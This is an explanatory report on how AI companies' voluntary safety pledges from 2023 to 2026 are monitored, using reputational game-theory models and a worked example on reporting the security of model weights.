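# Monitoring the voluntary commitments of AI companies: periodic reports, signatory meetings and reputational pressure

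## What have AI companies promised, and who checks?

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and that carries no penalty of its own. Since 2023, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly promised governments that they will test their models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft, label synthetic images and tell the public what their systems can and cannot do. Governments turned to pledges partly because companies can sign them quickly, while a legislature may need years to pass a law on a technology that changes every few months.

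Lawyers class pledges as soft law, meaning written rules or standards that are meant to guide conduct but are not legally binding. Codes of ethics and most technical standards are also soft law. The convener is the government or body that draws up a pledge or gathers the companies that sign it, and a signatory is a company that formally signs it. Monitoring is the regular collection and comparison of information on whether signatories do what they promised. Much of that information comes from self-reports, in which signatories describe how they have carried out the pledge. Verification means that someone other than the company checks its self-report.

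On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced the best-known pledge, a set of voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as the law firm Crowell & Moring recorded in *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September. The White House was the convener, and the fifteen companies were the signatories. The sixth of the eight promises in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* is to publish a report for every significant new public release of a model. Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

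Monitoring that promise would mean listing each of the fifteen companies' new models every year, looking for a report on each model and comparing its contents with the four items. A company could make this easier by publishing a yearly self-report of what it had released and reported, which an auditor could then verify. The White House asked for none of this, and its text sets no date for reporting progress, names no verifier and specifies no consequence for a breach. The reports promised under the sixth commitment describe models, so a company could publish excellent ones while neglecting the other seven promises.

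The scope clause makes compliance harder to check. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" of the company concerned. The White House did not define "more powerful" or a "significant" release, so each company decides for itself which of its products are covered. Companies may also leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish. That exception is sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company withheld a finding for safety or for its own convenience.

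Some of the remaining commitments are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The testing should give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, and bias. Companies also promised to join a forum for sharing safety standards, to reward outsiders who find flaws, and to build watermarks or similar marks for AI-made audio and images, along with tools for detecting them. Members of the public can look for a bounty scheme or try out a detection tool. The third commitment, to restrict access to unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), is harder to check because the public cannot see who inside a company has access. It is also hard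 to say what would count as breaking a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", or to support research on climate change and early cancer detection.

The companies intended the pledge to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. Several governments soon drew up stopgap measures of their own.

### From Ottawa to New Delhi

Canada's government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, and several dozen organisations have signed it, including the model developer Cohere and the telecoms company Telus. It covers accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Developers of systems open to the public also promise third-party audits before release, which goes further than the White House commitments.

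A month later the G7 governments issued the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a list of eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Organisations declare that they follow the code rather than formally signing it, and since 2025 they have been able to fill in a questionnaire that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes.

In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, twenty technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord, and others joined later. They promised to work against deceptive AI-generated audio, video and images that imitate candidates or mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. The promise was narrow and tied to that year's elections, which made it easier to judge than most.

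The British and South Korean governments convened the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 that produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to twenty. Unusually for these pledges, the signatories came from China and the United Arab Emirates as well as from the United States, Europe and South Korea. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document saying which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. The conveners set the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, as the deadline. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Companies gave up more in this promise than in any other pledge of the period, though each company sets its own thresholds.

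The European Union has two sets of voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under the AI Pact, which the European Commission opened for signature in September 2024, more than a hundred companies promised to prepare early for the AI Act, the Union's binding law on AI, by adopting a governance strategy, mapping the systems likely to count as high-risk and training their staff. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they meet duties the AI Act already imposes on them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

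In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments on red-teaming, data security and transparency drafted by China's AI Industry Alliance. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, developers made more modest commitments to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures.

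### The White House Accord of 2026

The second Trump administration at first relied on testing by the government. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, announced agreements that allow it to evaluate companies' models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June the president ordered a voluntary regime for examining the most advanced models before release. These arrangements check the models rather than whether companies keep their promises, and the public can learn little about the results. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only the companies taking part would see the details of the review framework.

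On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a one-page public pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD were at the White House that day but did not sign, nor did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, summarised reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had proposed the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it, which would mean that one of the companies being monitored wrote the terms.

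Those terms are still more specific about checking than the 2023 commitments. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team tests whether these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses them too. An independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. At a meeting with officials in December, they set target dates for hiring auditors and convening the board committees.

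This design has two weaknesses. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so six auditors could apply six different standards. The findings also go to the board, and none of the four layers reports to the public, so customers and journalists who want to know how a signatory is doing depend on what the company chooses to release. The accord is not legally enforceable, though its text says its measures may one day enter law. Trump called it "morally binding" and, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) noted, described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

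### Did anyone sign the Dumfries House Principles?

The most recent text, a set of ten principles, is the hardest to classify. In September 2026 King Charles III gathered about 60 people, mostly from the technology industry, at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, then confidentially consulted the participants. The foundation published the principles on 4 December, and the King marked the occasion with a reception at Buckingham Palace.

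The principles are broad. AI should serve people and the environment and be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and developers must address its unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", according to the Associated Press. Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* adds firmer points: rigorous testing before deployment; human responsibility for decisions about killing, criminal conviction and access to healthcare; and international agreement on red lines in areas such as biological weapons.

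Press accounts differ on how the companies responded to this text. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reports that leading firms, including Nvidia, agreed to the principles. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, also reported an agreement, but added that the principles have no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism.

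The Ditchley Foundation's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), supports the second half of Faisal's account. It lists people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those who "contributed to the development of the Principles", but mentions no signatures or signatories. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, "welcomed" the principles in the same announcement, which expresses approval without committing OpenAI to them. The King's Foundation, the royal charity based at Dumfries House, likewise thanked those who had attended and contributed, in a statement by D'Cruz (2026), *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*.

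The companies helped write the principles and praised them, but there is no public sign that any of them formally signed. The foundation says its aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system". On a strict reading, the principles are soft law but not a voluntary commitment. They describe how AI ought to be and do not commit any particular company to act by a particular date, so a monitor would have no company's conduct to compare with them.

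### Promises and checks compared

The table compares the eight main pledges with the Dumfries House Principles. "Progress reports" are accounts of how a company has carried out the pledge, not documents about a single model.

| Pledge and date | Convener | Signatories | Progress reports due? | Do signatories meet? | Who verifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July and September 2023 | US government | 7, then 8 more | No | Only in a forum on safety standards | Nobody |
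| Canada's code, September 2023 | Canadian government | Several dozen | No | No schedule | Third-party auditors, before release of public systems |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 governments | No signature needed | Optional, through the OECD | No schedule | Nobody; the OECD publishes the answers |
| AI Elections Accord, February 2024 | Munich Security Conference | 20 at launch | No fixed date; some companies posted updates | No schedule | Nobody |
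| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | UK and South Korea | 16, later 20 | A safety framework by February 2025, then no schedule | Only at the AI summits | Nobody |
| EU AI Pact, September 2024 | European Commission | More than 100 at launch | Companies invited to report after a year | Commission workshops | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | European Commission | About two dozen in the first weeks | Yes, to the EU's AI Office, for the most capable models | Yes, in a taskforce | The AI Office |
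| White House Accord, September 2026 | US government | 6 | To the company's own board | Yes, "regularly" | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | King Charles III and the Ditchley Foundation | None published | None announced | None announced | Nobody |

Most of the last column is empty. The companies made detailed promises in 2023 and 2024, but the conveners mostly left it to anyone interested to find out what became of them. When there is an outside checker, the company usually chooses and pays it, as under the Canadian code and the 2026 accord. The EU code is the only one under which signatories owe regular documents to a body they did not choose. That body is backed by a statute, so voluntary commitment alone probably does not explain the difference.

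The table also shows that public reporting and verification do not always go together. Companies have published reports under the G7 code, but nobody audits the reports, so a company can exaggerate its compliance. The 2026 accord provides for audits, but the public may never see the results, even if a company fails.

A survey published in 2021 by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant catalogued 634 soft-law programmes on AI from governments, companies, professional bodies and non-profit groups. Only about three in ten publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Even that share probably overstates how many had effective mechanisms, because the survey recorded what programmes announced, not whether anybody used it, and a mechanism may be no more than an internal committee.

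## How could concern for its reputation make a company keep a promise?

The only consequence a company usually faces for breaking a voluntary pledge is how other people respond. Reputational pressure is the incentive to keep its pledge that comes from expecting customers, investors, employees, governments or rivals to react if it doesn't.

A breach has consequences for the company only if four things happen. Someone outside must notice it and trace it to that company rather than to a supplier or the industry in general. People with some power over the company must then decide that the breach matters and act on that judgement by cancelling a contract, selling shares or resigning. Any of these steps can fail. OpenAI's contracts once barred departing employees from disparaging the company, which silenced some of the people most likely to know about a breach. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator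 of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) recounts how OpenAI dropped the clauses after Vox investigated them.

### The condition for keeping a pledge

A company that cares only about money will keep a pledge if

c ≤ p × q × L

Here c is the cost of compliance, including testing, delay and lost sales. On the right-hand side, p is the chance that outsiders notice a breach and trace it to the company, q is the chance that an audience then cares enough to act, and L is what the company loses if the audience acts. Their product, pqL, is the expected loss from breaking the pledge. If any one of the three is very low, the expected loss can be small even when the other two are high.

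Suppose a company has promised to run a set of safety tests before each major release. In this example, which uses invented figures, keeping the promise costs $20m. If an audience learns of a breach, there is a one in five chance that the audience acts, in which case the company loses $500m.

| Situation (invented figures) | c | p | q | L | Expected loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
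| No regular reports | $20m | 0.1 | 0.2 | $500m | $10m | Break the pledge |
| Regular reports | $20m | 0.5 | 0.2 | $500m | $50m | Keep it |
| Regular reports, fierce competition | $60m | 0.5 | 0.1 | $500m | $25m | Break it |
| Fierce competition, every breach noticed | $60m | 1.0 | 0.1 | $500m | $50m | Break it |

Without regular reports, the company saves $20m by skipping the tests and expects to lose $10m, so it skips them. If reports raise p to 0.5, the expected loss rises to $50m and the company runs the tests. The break-even value of p is c ÷ (q × L), or 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2, so monitoring in this example only has to catch a little more than one breach in five.

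Competition can make it worthwhile to break the pledge. If a rival is about to launch a similar model, a month of testing costs far more in lost sales, so suppose that c triples to $60m. Customers who badly want the new model may also be more forgiving, so suppose that q falls by half. The break-even value of p is now 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, the company breaks its pledge even if everyone can see it doing so, and better monitoring cannot help unless q or L also rises or c falls.

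The company acts on its own estimates of these terms, which may be wrong. A nervous board may overestimate p and keep a pledge that nobody is checking. A company may also run the tests because its managers believe in them or because its engineers need the results anyway. In that case, its good record doesn't show whether monitoring works.

### What reports and meetings can change

Regular self-reports mainly raise p, the chance that outsiders notice a broken promise. If a company owes a report every March, outsiders can notice in April that it hasn't arrived, whereas they may never notice that a document with no due date is missing. Reports with the same headings from every signatory also let readers compare companies without investigating each one. Reports may slightly raise L, the reputational loss if a breach is noticed, since a company that breaks its pledge and then publishes a false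 account of it has done two things wrong. They also add slightly to c, the cost of keeping the promise, because somebody has to write them.

Signatory meetings mainly affect q and L, because the company meets officials who may buy its products or regulate it, and rivals whose cooperation it may need. Meetings can also raise p, because another developer's engineers are better than most journalists at spotting a test that was too easy. They may also lower c, part of which is the fear that competitors will skip testing and launch first. A company that learns its rivals are also waiting has less to fear. But rivals who meet often may become reluctant to embarrass one another, which would lower q.

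### Why a good name is worth money

The largest number in the example, L, needs explaining. Why would anyone stop dealing with a company because it broke a promise that had no legal force? Scholars of international law have long asked a similar question about states, which often keep treaties that no court or police force can enforce. Guzman (2008), in *Reputation and International Law*, argues that states do so partly to protect a reputation for compliance. That reputation makes their promises credible, which they need in order to cooperate.

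Guzman's book *How International Law Works* describes three incentives to comply, which the political scientist Thompson summarises as reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Reciprocity is the fear that others will stop cooperating if you do. For example, an AI developer that stopped sharing safety findings might lead its rivals to stop sharing theirs. Retaliation is deliberate punishment, such as a government cancelling a contract to penalise a developer. Reputation affects what others expect a company to do next. A hospital that learns that a developer skipped promised tests may choose another supplier because it doubts the developer's other promises, not because it wants to punish the developer.

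This difference matters for q because deliberate punishment usually makes the punisher worse off in some way, so people are tempted to leave it to others. A customer who stops buying out of distrust is protecting itself, and needs no public spirit to do so.

The argument depends on repeated dealings. A company that expected to sell one model and then close would have no future business to lose. In the example, L might be $50m a year in lost business for ten years. A company that plans only two years ahead would count $100m of that, so even with regular reports its expected loss would fall from $50m to $10m, half the cost of compliance. A company may plan only a short way ahead because it is running out of cash or expects a takeover. Others may believe that the first developer to build a much more capable system will dominate the market for good. They will see any delay as very harmful and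 put little value on their reputation with customers who will soon have nowhere else to go.

Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that the effects of reputation are weaker and more complicated than the standard view suggests. One of their reasons is that a state has several reputations, so it can break its word on one subject and still find partners on another. The same is plausible for companies. A developer that publishes its safety tests late may still be known for reliable servers, and a bank that buys its software may care only about the servers. L is then only the business that depends on safety promises, which may be a small part of the total.

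Audiences also disagree about what counts as good conduct. *Reputation as a Disciplinarian of International Organizations* (2019), a study of bodies such as the United Nations, argues that trying to keep a "good" reputation can pull an organisation in many directions, because it has several audiences. An AI company that delays a release to finish its tests may please safety researchers and annoy its shareholders. Whether concern for its reputation encourages the company to keep its pledge depends on which group can hurt the company more.

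In Guzman's theory, a state that makes a legal commitment offers its reputation as collateral. Signatories of a soft-law commitment, such as a voluntary pledge, offer less because the text usually makes clear that they are not legally bound. They can later describe a breach as a change of policy, and some of their audience will accept that.

### Telling part of the truth

The example assumed that reports would raise p from 0.1 to 0.5, but the company writes the reports and can include good news while leaving out bad. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, modelled this problem for companies that report on their environmental record. They define greenwash as disclosing good information without fully disclosing the bad, so that the company looks better than it is.

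In their model a company has two activities, each of which either succeeds and is worth u or fails and is worth a smaller amount, d. The manager may or may not know the results. He can reveal or withhold what he knows, but he cannot lie, because outsiders can verify anything he discloses. An activist investigates any company that announces one success and says nothing about its other activity. If the company was hiding a failure, the activist has a probability α of finding out and imposing a penalty P, perhaps by organising a boycott.

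The most that a company can gain by hiding the failure is u − d. Selective disclosure therefore stops entirely once

α × P ≥ u − d

This has the same shape as the condition for keeping a pledge. The chance α combines p and q, P corresponds to L, and u − d is the cost of being honest. If hiding a failure were worth $30m and the activist had a one in five chance of catching it, the penalty would have to reach $150m. (These figures are also invented.)

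Weaker pressure has mixed effects. A company that everyone expects to do badly reports everything, since it gains a lot from a success and loses little by admitting a failure. Companies with middling reputations are the most tempted to report selectively. A company with a very good reputation may disclose nothing when its results are mixed, because people already assume it did well. More pressure always reduces greenwash, but it makes some of these good performers disclose nothing, especially if they do not know their own results well.

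Lyon and Maxwell's remedy is to improve the company's knowledge of its own performance. If everyone knows that a manager has the results, people will take silence as bad news, so the manager might as well disclose them. For AI, this suggests that a pledge should name the tests and require a result for each, so that a missing result would look suspicious. An exception for dangerous findings, like the one in the White House commitments, would give companies an innocent explanation for leaving one out.

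The model's assumption that companies cannot lie is hard to accept for AI. Outsiders cannot rerun a test on an unreleased AI model, so they can verify a report on it only if an auditor has access, which most pledges do not provide for. Lyon and Maxwell also assume that the activist looks into every partial report, whereas real watchdogs have small budgets and choose their targets. Finally, the company in their model chooses only what to disclose, not how to behave, so a heavy penalty for selective reporting could produce an honest account of poor safety work without improving that work.

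There is some evidence that companies respond to scrutiny roughly as the model predicts. In a 2016 article for the London School of Economics (LSE), researchers described their analysis of environmental disclosures made by thousands of companies in 46 countries between 2005 and 2008. Their results suggest that scrutiny from civil society is a key influence on whether companies disclose selectively. However, the study was observational, and environmental groups had spent decades learning what to look for in such disclosures, while AI watchdogs have had only a few years.

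### Who signs, and who pays for a scandal

Signing a pledge brings benefits, such as a photograph with a minister, a line in a sales brochure or a little goodwill from regulators. These benefits can also attract companies that have no intention of complying.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that signing is worth $30m to a company. A strong performer already does most of what the commitment requires, so complying costs it only $5m. A weak performer would have to spend $60m. If breaches are hard to see and the expected loss from breaking the promise is only $10m, the weak company does best by signing and not complying, which leaves it $20m ahead. The strong company also signs, and the public cannot tell them apart. Economists call this adverse selection, because the offer attracts the companies it should keep out. As people learn that signing means little, it becomes worth less to the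 strong company too.

If regular reports raise the expected loss to $50m, the weak company would lose $20m by signing and cheating and $30m by signing and complying, so it does not sign. The strong company still signs. Monitoring then improves the list of signatories without changing how any company behaves. It also shortens the list, which a government that wants a big launch may not welcome.

Loose rules may let companies use a voluntary programme as cover for weak performance. From the mid-1990s the US Department of Energy let companies report cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions voluntarily, and they could report on single projects rather than the whole company. Lyon and Maxwell describe research by Kim and Lyon, which found that electric utilities in the programme reported reductions between 1995 and 2003 while their actual emissions rose. Utilities outside it cut their emissions over the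 same period. This looks like weak performers signing up for cover, though a utility whose emissions were growing for other reasons might have joined sincerely.

Concern for reputation can also keep companies from signing at all. Lyon and Maxwell observe that activists are often angrier with a company that claims virtue and falls short than with one that never made the claim. Activists denounced BP at the 2002 Earth Summit after it had advertised its efforts on global warming, while Exxon, then among the loudest sceptics about climate change, attracted less attention. A company that expects this treatment may decide it is safer not to sign, even if it would have kept most of the promise.

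Companies in one industry also share a reputation. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989, the other major oil companies that the accounting researcher Patten studied doubled, on average, the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters. Lyon and Maxwell attribute this to closer scrutiny of the whole industry. AI developers have at least as much reason to fear one another's accidents, because most of the public knows little about the differences between them.

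A shared reputation gives careful companies a motive to watch careless ones, which is one argument for regular meetings. But it also weakens a careless company's own incentive to keep its promise. If the $500m loss falls equally on ten companies, the one that broke the pledge bears $50m of it. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.2, its expected loss is $5m, which is less than the $20m it saves by skipping the tests. This is free riding, because the company keeps all of the saving while its rivals bear most of the loss. Reports that name each company and give its results separately help, because customers can then blame the right firm.

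Signatories may also free ride on each other's efforts to police the pledge. Every signatory benefits when one of them exposes a cheat, but only the accuser risks a quarrel, a lawsuit or closer scrutiny of its own record, so each may wait for another to speak up.

### Pledges in a race between developers

Since about 2020 a group of researchers has modelled AI pledges with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves faster, at speed s. If a disaster happens, the unsafe developer loses everything it has won.

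When the prize is large, arithmetic gives three ranges of risk. Two safe developers finish together and get half the prize each. Two unsafe developers also split the prize but finish s times as fast, so they earn s times as much per round if no disaster happens. Both do better by being safe if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/s.

An unsafe developer takes the whole prize if its rival is safe, while a safe developer gets almost nothing if its rival is unsafe. If a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, rushing is the better choice until the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, the value that Han and colleagues use in most of their simulations, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between those thresholds, both developers would be better off if both were careful, yet each has reason to rush. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments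 through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), which has the same three ranges but no pledges, concludes that the middle one needs additional measures.

Han and colleagues then let the developers make a pledge. Before racing, each says whether it will commit to safety, and the agreement holds only if both accept. A developer that refuses can rush without punishment. If one signs and rushes anyway, its rival or an outside institution can slow its development. When the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to sign, keep the promise and punish developers that break theirs. As the risk rises further, developers act safely without an agreement. When the risk is below 33%, developers that openly refuse to commit dominate, which is the best result for the two racers in this model.

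The result depends on punishment that slows the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little. It is strongest when punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 units and the cheat by a full unit, from 1.5 to 0.5. When both lose a full unit of speed, developers that sign and cheat can reappear. Results in the middle range are also weaker when an institution punishes less severely. The strategies include free riders, which keep their own promises but never give up speed to punish anyone else.

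In the model, signing a pledge is voluntary, but the pledge is binding afterwards. A later overview of this line of research, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), repeats that participants accept sanctions for misbehaviour. Most real AI pledges include no such sanctions. Han and colleagues suggest that a sanction could work by directly affecting a cheat's public reputation. To replace the loss of speed that punishes cheats in the model, reputational pressure would have to hurt the cheat badly while doing very little harm to the people applying it. Customers who leave out of distrust might lose little by doing so, but surveys and market studies would be needed to find out whether enough of them leave to hurt the company badly.

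Two other assumptions make the pledge look better than it is. A developer in the model can see that its rival has broken the agreement, which amounts to setting p at 1. The model also counts only the racers' gains, so a disaster destroys the winner's profits and harms nobody else. The 33% threshold therefore doesn't show how much risk the public should accept.

### When users depend on the news

Recent models no longer assume that breaches are visible, and they account for who finds out about them. In the 2025 study by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, developers choose whether to make a safe product and users choose whether to adopt it. Some users follow, at a cost, a careful news outlet that is right with probability a. Others follow a careless outlet that is right only half the time, adopt every product, or adopt none. No government intervenes.

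Only the followers of the careful outlet treat safe and unsafe products differently. They adopt a safe product with probability a, and an unsafe one with probability 1 − a, when the outlet makes a mistake. Given the payoffs in the model, a developer does better by making a safe product if

c ≤ (2a − 1) × f × b

where f is the share of users who follow the careful outlet and b is what the developer earns when a user adopts its product. The three terms on the right do roughly the work of p, q and L. Accuracy enters as 2a − 1 because errors do harm in both directions. The outlet sometimes clears an unsafe developer and sometimes accuses a safe one, which then loses customers in spite of its spending on safety. If the outlet is right half the time, the right-hand side is zero and safety never pays.

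With a at 0.9, b at 0.4 and a safety cost of 0.1, at least 31% of users must follow the careful outlet. At a safety cost of 0.2, the minimum share rises to 63%. In the simulations, cooperation breaks down once the cost of safety passes about 0.25 or the cost of good information passes about 0.35.

Cooperation is also unstable where it survives. When most products are safe, users stop paying for information and adopt whatever is on offer. Unsafe developers then multiply, good information becomes valuable again, and the cycle repeats. In one simulation, the population kept cycling when half of the developers started out safe, but when 45% did, it collapsed into unsafe products that nobody would use. Of about 1.2 million starting points, 38.6% ended in that collapse. This share is not a forecast, and simulated populations could escape the collapse if their members occasionally tried a random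 strategy. The cycle is still a good reason to publish reports on a fixed schedule, since public attention is likely to be lowest when companies have behaved well for a while.

News outlets have costs and reputations of their own. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, therefore treat commentators as self-interested players. A commentator can pay to investigate a developer and get the verdict right, or guess and be wrong with some probability. It gains reputation from a correct verdict and loses some from a wrong one. If all users follow its advice, investigating pays when

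cost of investigating < chance that a guess is wrong × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong)

Safe development is stable even without an active regulator if commentators find it worthwhile to investigate and adoption is worth more to the developer than safety costs. For example, when a guess is wrong half the time and the gain and loss are both 1, a commentator will investigate at a cost of 0.5 but not at a cost of 5. The model makes the second condition easier to meet, because an unsafe developer in this state of the model loses every customer.

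Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles in single-round games. The simulated commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough, and the simulated developers mostly chose safety when commentators investigated them. A language model playing a journalist has no career to protect, so this is weak evidence about people or companies.

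Comparing six reports with the same headings takes a journalist much less work than interviewing insiders to learn whether a company ran its tests. Regular reports can therefore raise p even if few members of the public read them, provided that they make it worthwhile for a few specialists to investigate. Users still have to heed what the specialists find. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which models users, developers and regulators without the media, also finds that discerning users are vital.

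Both media models rely on users to punish unsafe companies, and Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say that theirs covers only harm to the immediate user. That suits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the patient and the hospital have good reason to care. But many AI pledges concern harm to other people, such as biological attacks or cyberattacks carried out with a model's help. A customer who uses a model to write marketing copy loses nothing when its developer skips biological risk tests, so most of the pressure to keep these promises has to come from governments, employees and investors.

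## What do companies report, and what can a reader learn from it?

Regular reports make a broken pledge easier to notice only if they contain statements that could turn out to be false. Readers can't check a statement like "we take security seriously". Whether signatories write anything more useful depends mostly on six features of the reporting scheme: common questions, measurable indicators, a baseline, a fixed interval, publication and verification.

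Signatories should all answer the same questions, because companies otherwise tend to write about the subjects they handle best. Sara Hooker of Cohere told an audience at the Paris summit, when developers had begun to publish their responses to the Seoul commitments, that her company had concentrated on privacy, security, data and languages, while others cared more about long-term risks. She wished policymakers luck in reconciling the results (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). The questions should also stay the same from year to year, as they do in the questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies, sends to developers.

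A measurable indicator is one that two people would count the same way, such as the share of new models that an outside team tested before release. Lisa Soder of the think tank Interface complained in Paris that the companies' documents were full of phrases like "we may decide" and "we aim to decide". Nothing a company did later could prove such statements false. Microsoft has argued that nobody can properly assess progress if each organisation measures it differently, according to IT Brief Australia.

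A baseline is the value of an indicator when the pledge begins. If a developer reports that outside teams tested 80% of its models this year, readers need to know whether the figure was 20% or 85% before it signed. Without a baseline, a company can take credit for things it was already doing.

With a fixed interval, readers can tell when a report is late, but some developers release several models in the year between reports. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study of the reporting scheme for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) code, suggests that companies could update their reports after a big jump in capability or a major incident instead of on a rigid cycle. But each company would then decide what counts as big or major. A yearly deadline with extra reports after such events would be harder to avoid.

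A published report reaches readers the company did not choose, including rivals, journalists and its own engineers, and some of them will know whether it is true. Verification is more complicated and is easiest to understand through the example of a specific promise.

### One promise, two kinds of answer

In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. The OECD also asks about this in its *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the questionnaire that goes with the G7 code. The questions include how a company protects its most valuable secrets, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights", and how it keeps the weights in a secure environment.

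The reply in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to two sections of the company's website. Anthropic gives the same sentence in answer to four neighbouring questions on cybersecurity, known flaws, security reviews and insider threats. It may well have described good protection on those web pages, but it can edit them at any time, so a reader in 2027 may not be able to tell what the company claimed in April 2025.

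The table breaks the promise into five items. The answers and figures are invented.

| Report item | Vague answer | Checkable answer | Who could contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people can copy the weights of an unreleased model? | "Access is limited to authorised staff." | 85, including contractors, down from 240 a year ago | An auditor with the access records; an employee |
| Does copying them need a second person's approval? | "We apply strong internal controls." | Yes, on nine of our ten storage systems, and on the tenth by June | An auditor; an employee |
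| Who has tried to break in at the company's request? | "We test our defences regularly." | A named security firm, for four weeks in March; it reached the weights once | The security firm |
| How fast does the company repair serious faults? | "We address issues promptly." | 11 found, nine repaired within 90 days | An auditor; the security firm, for the faults it found |
| Has anyone taken weights without permission? | "We know of no material incident." | No thefts; one attempt, which we reported to the government within three days | The government agency; an employee; a journalist |

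If a developer reports that 85 people have access to its servers, an employee who knows that 300 do can contradict the figure. The same employee could hardly disprove a statement that access is "limited to authorised staff", since the company decides whom to authorise. Members of the public cannot count the people with access, so for them the specific answer is as hard to confirm as the vague one.

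The wording of the items still matters. A company could cut the first number by moving the work to a contractor, so the count includes contractors. The fifth item needs a definition of an attempt, or one company will count every suspicious email and another will count nothing. Only the break-in test and the record of thefts measure whether the protection works. The other three describe precautions, and a determined foreign intelligence service might get past all of them.

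Some of this information would also help a thief, so a company should not announce which storage system lacks a second approval. It could publish the totals and show the details to an auditor. Wherever it withholds an answer, it could say so and name the person who has seen it, so that readers can tell withheld answers from missing ones.

### The ladder of verification

Methods of checking a company's self-report are often ranked, from taking the company's word up to relying on people who can expose a lie. Each method can detect things that the others tend to miss.

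A company's unverified self-report can still expose some failures. Readers can see that an answer is missing, that this year's baseline does not match last year's figure, or that a storage system due for repair by June is no longer mentioned. But they cannot detect a false figure that the company repeats consistently.

Engineers at a rival developer might ask whether the backups of the weights are on the nine protected systems or on the tenth, which is unprotected. Such questions can reveal answers that are true but misleading, although rivals can't inspect the records.

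The convener's officials can enforce deadlines, send back incomplete answers and ask for documents that the public will not see. A reviewer who reads every report will also notice when one signatory's claims differ sharply from the others'. A review will detect more if the convener has technical staff and is willing to antagonize companies that signed voluntarily.

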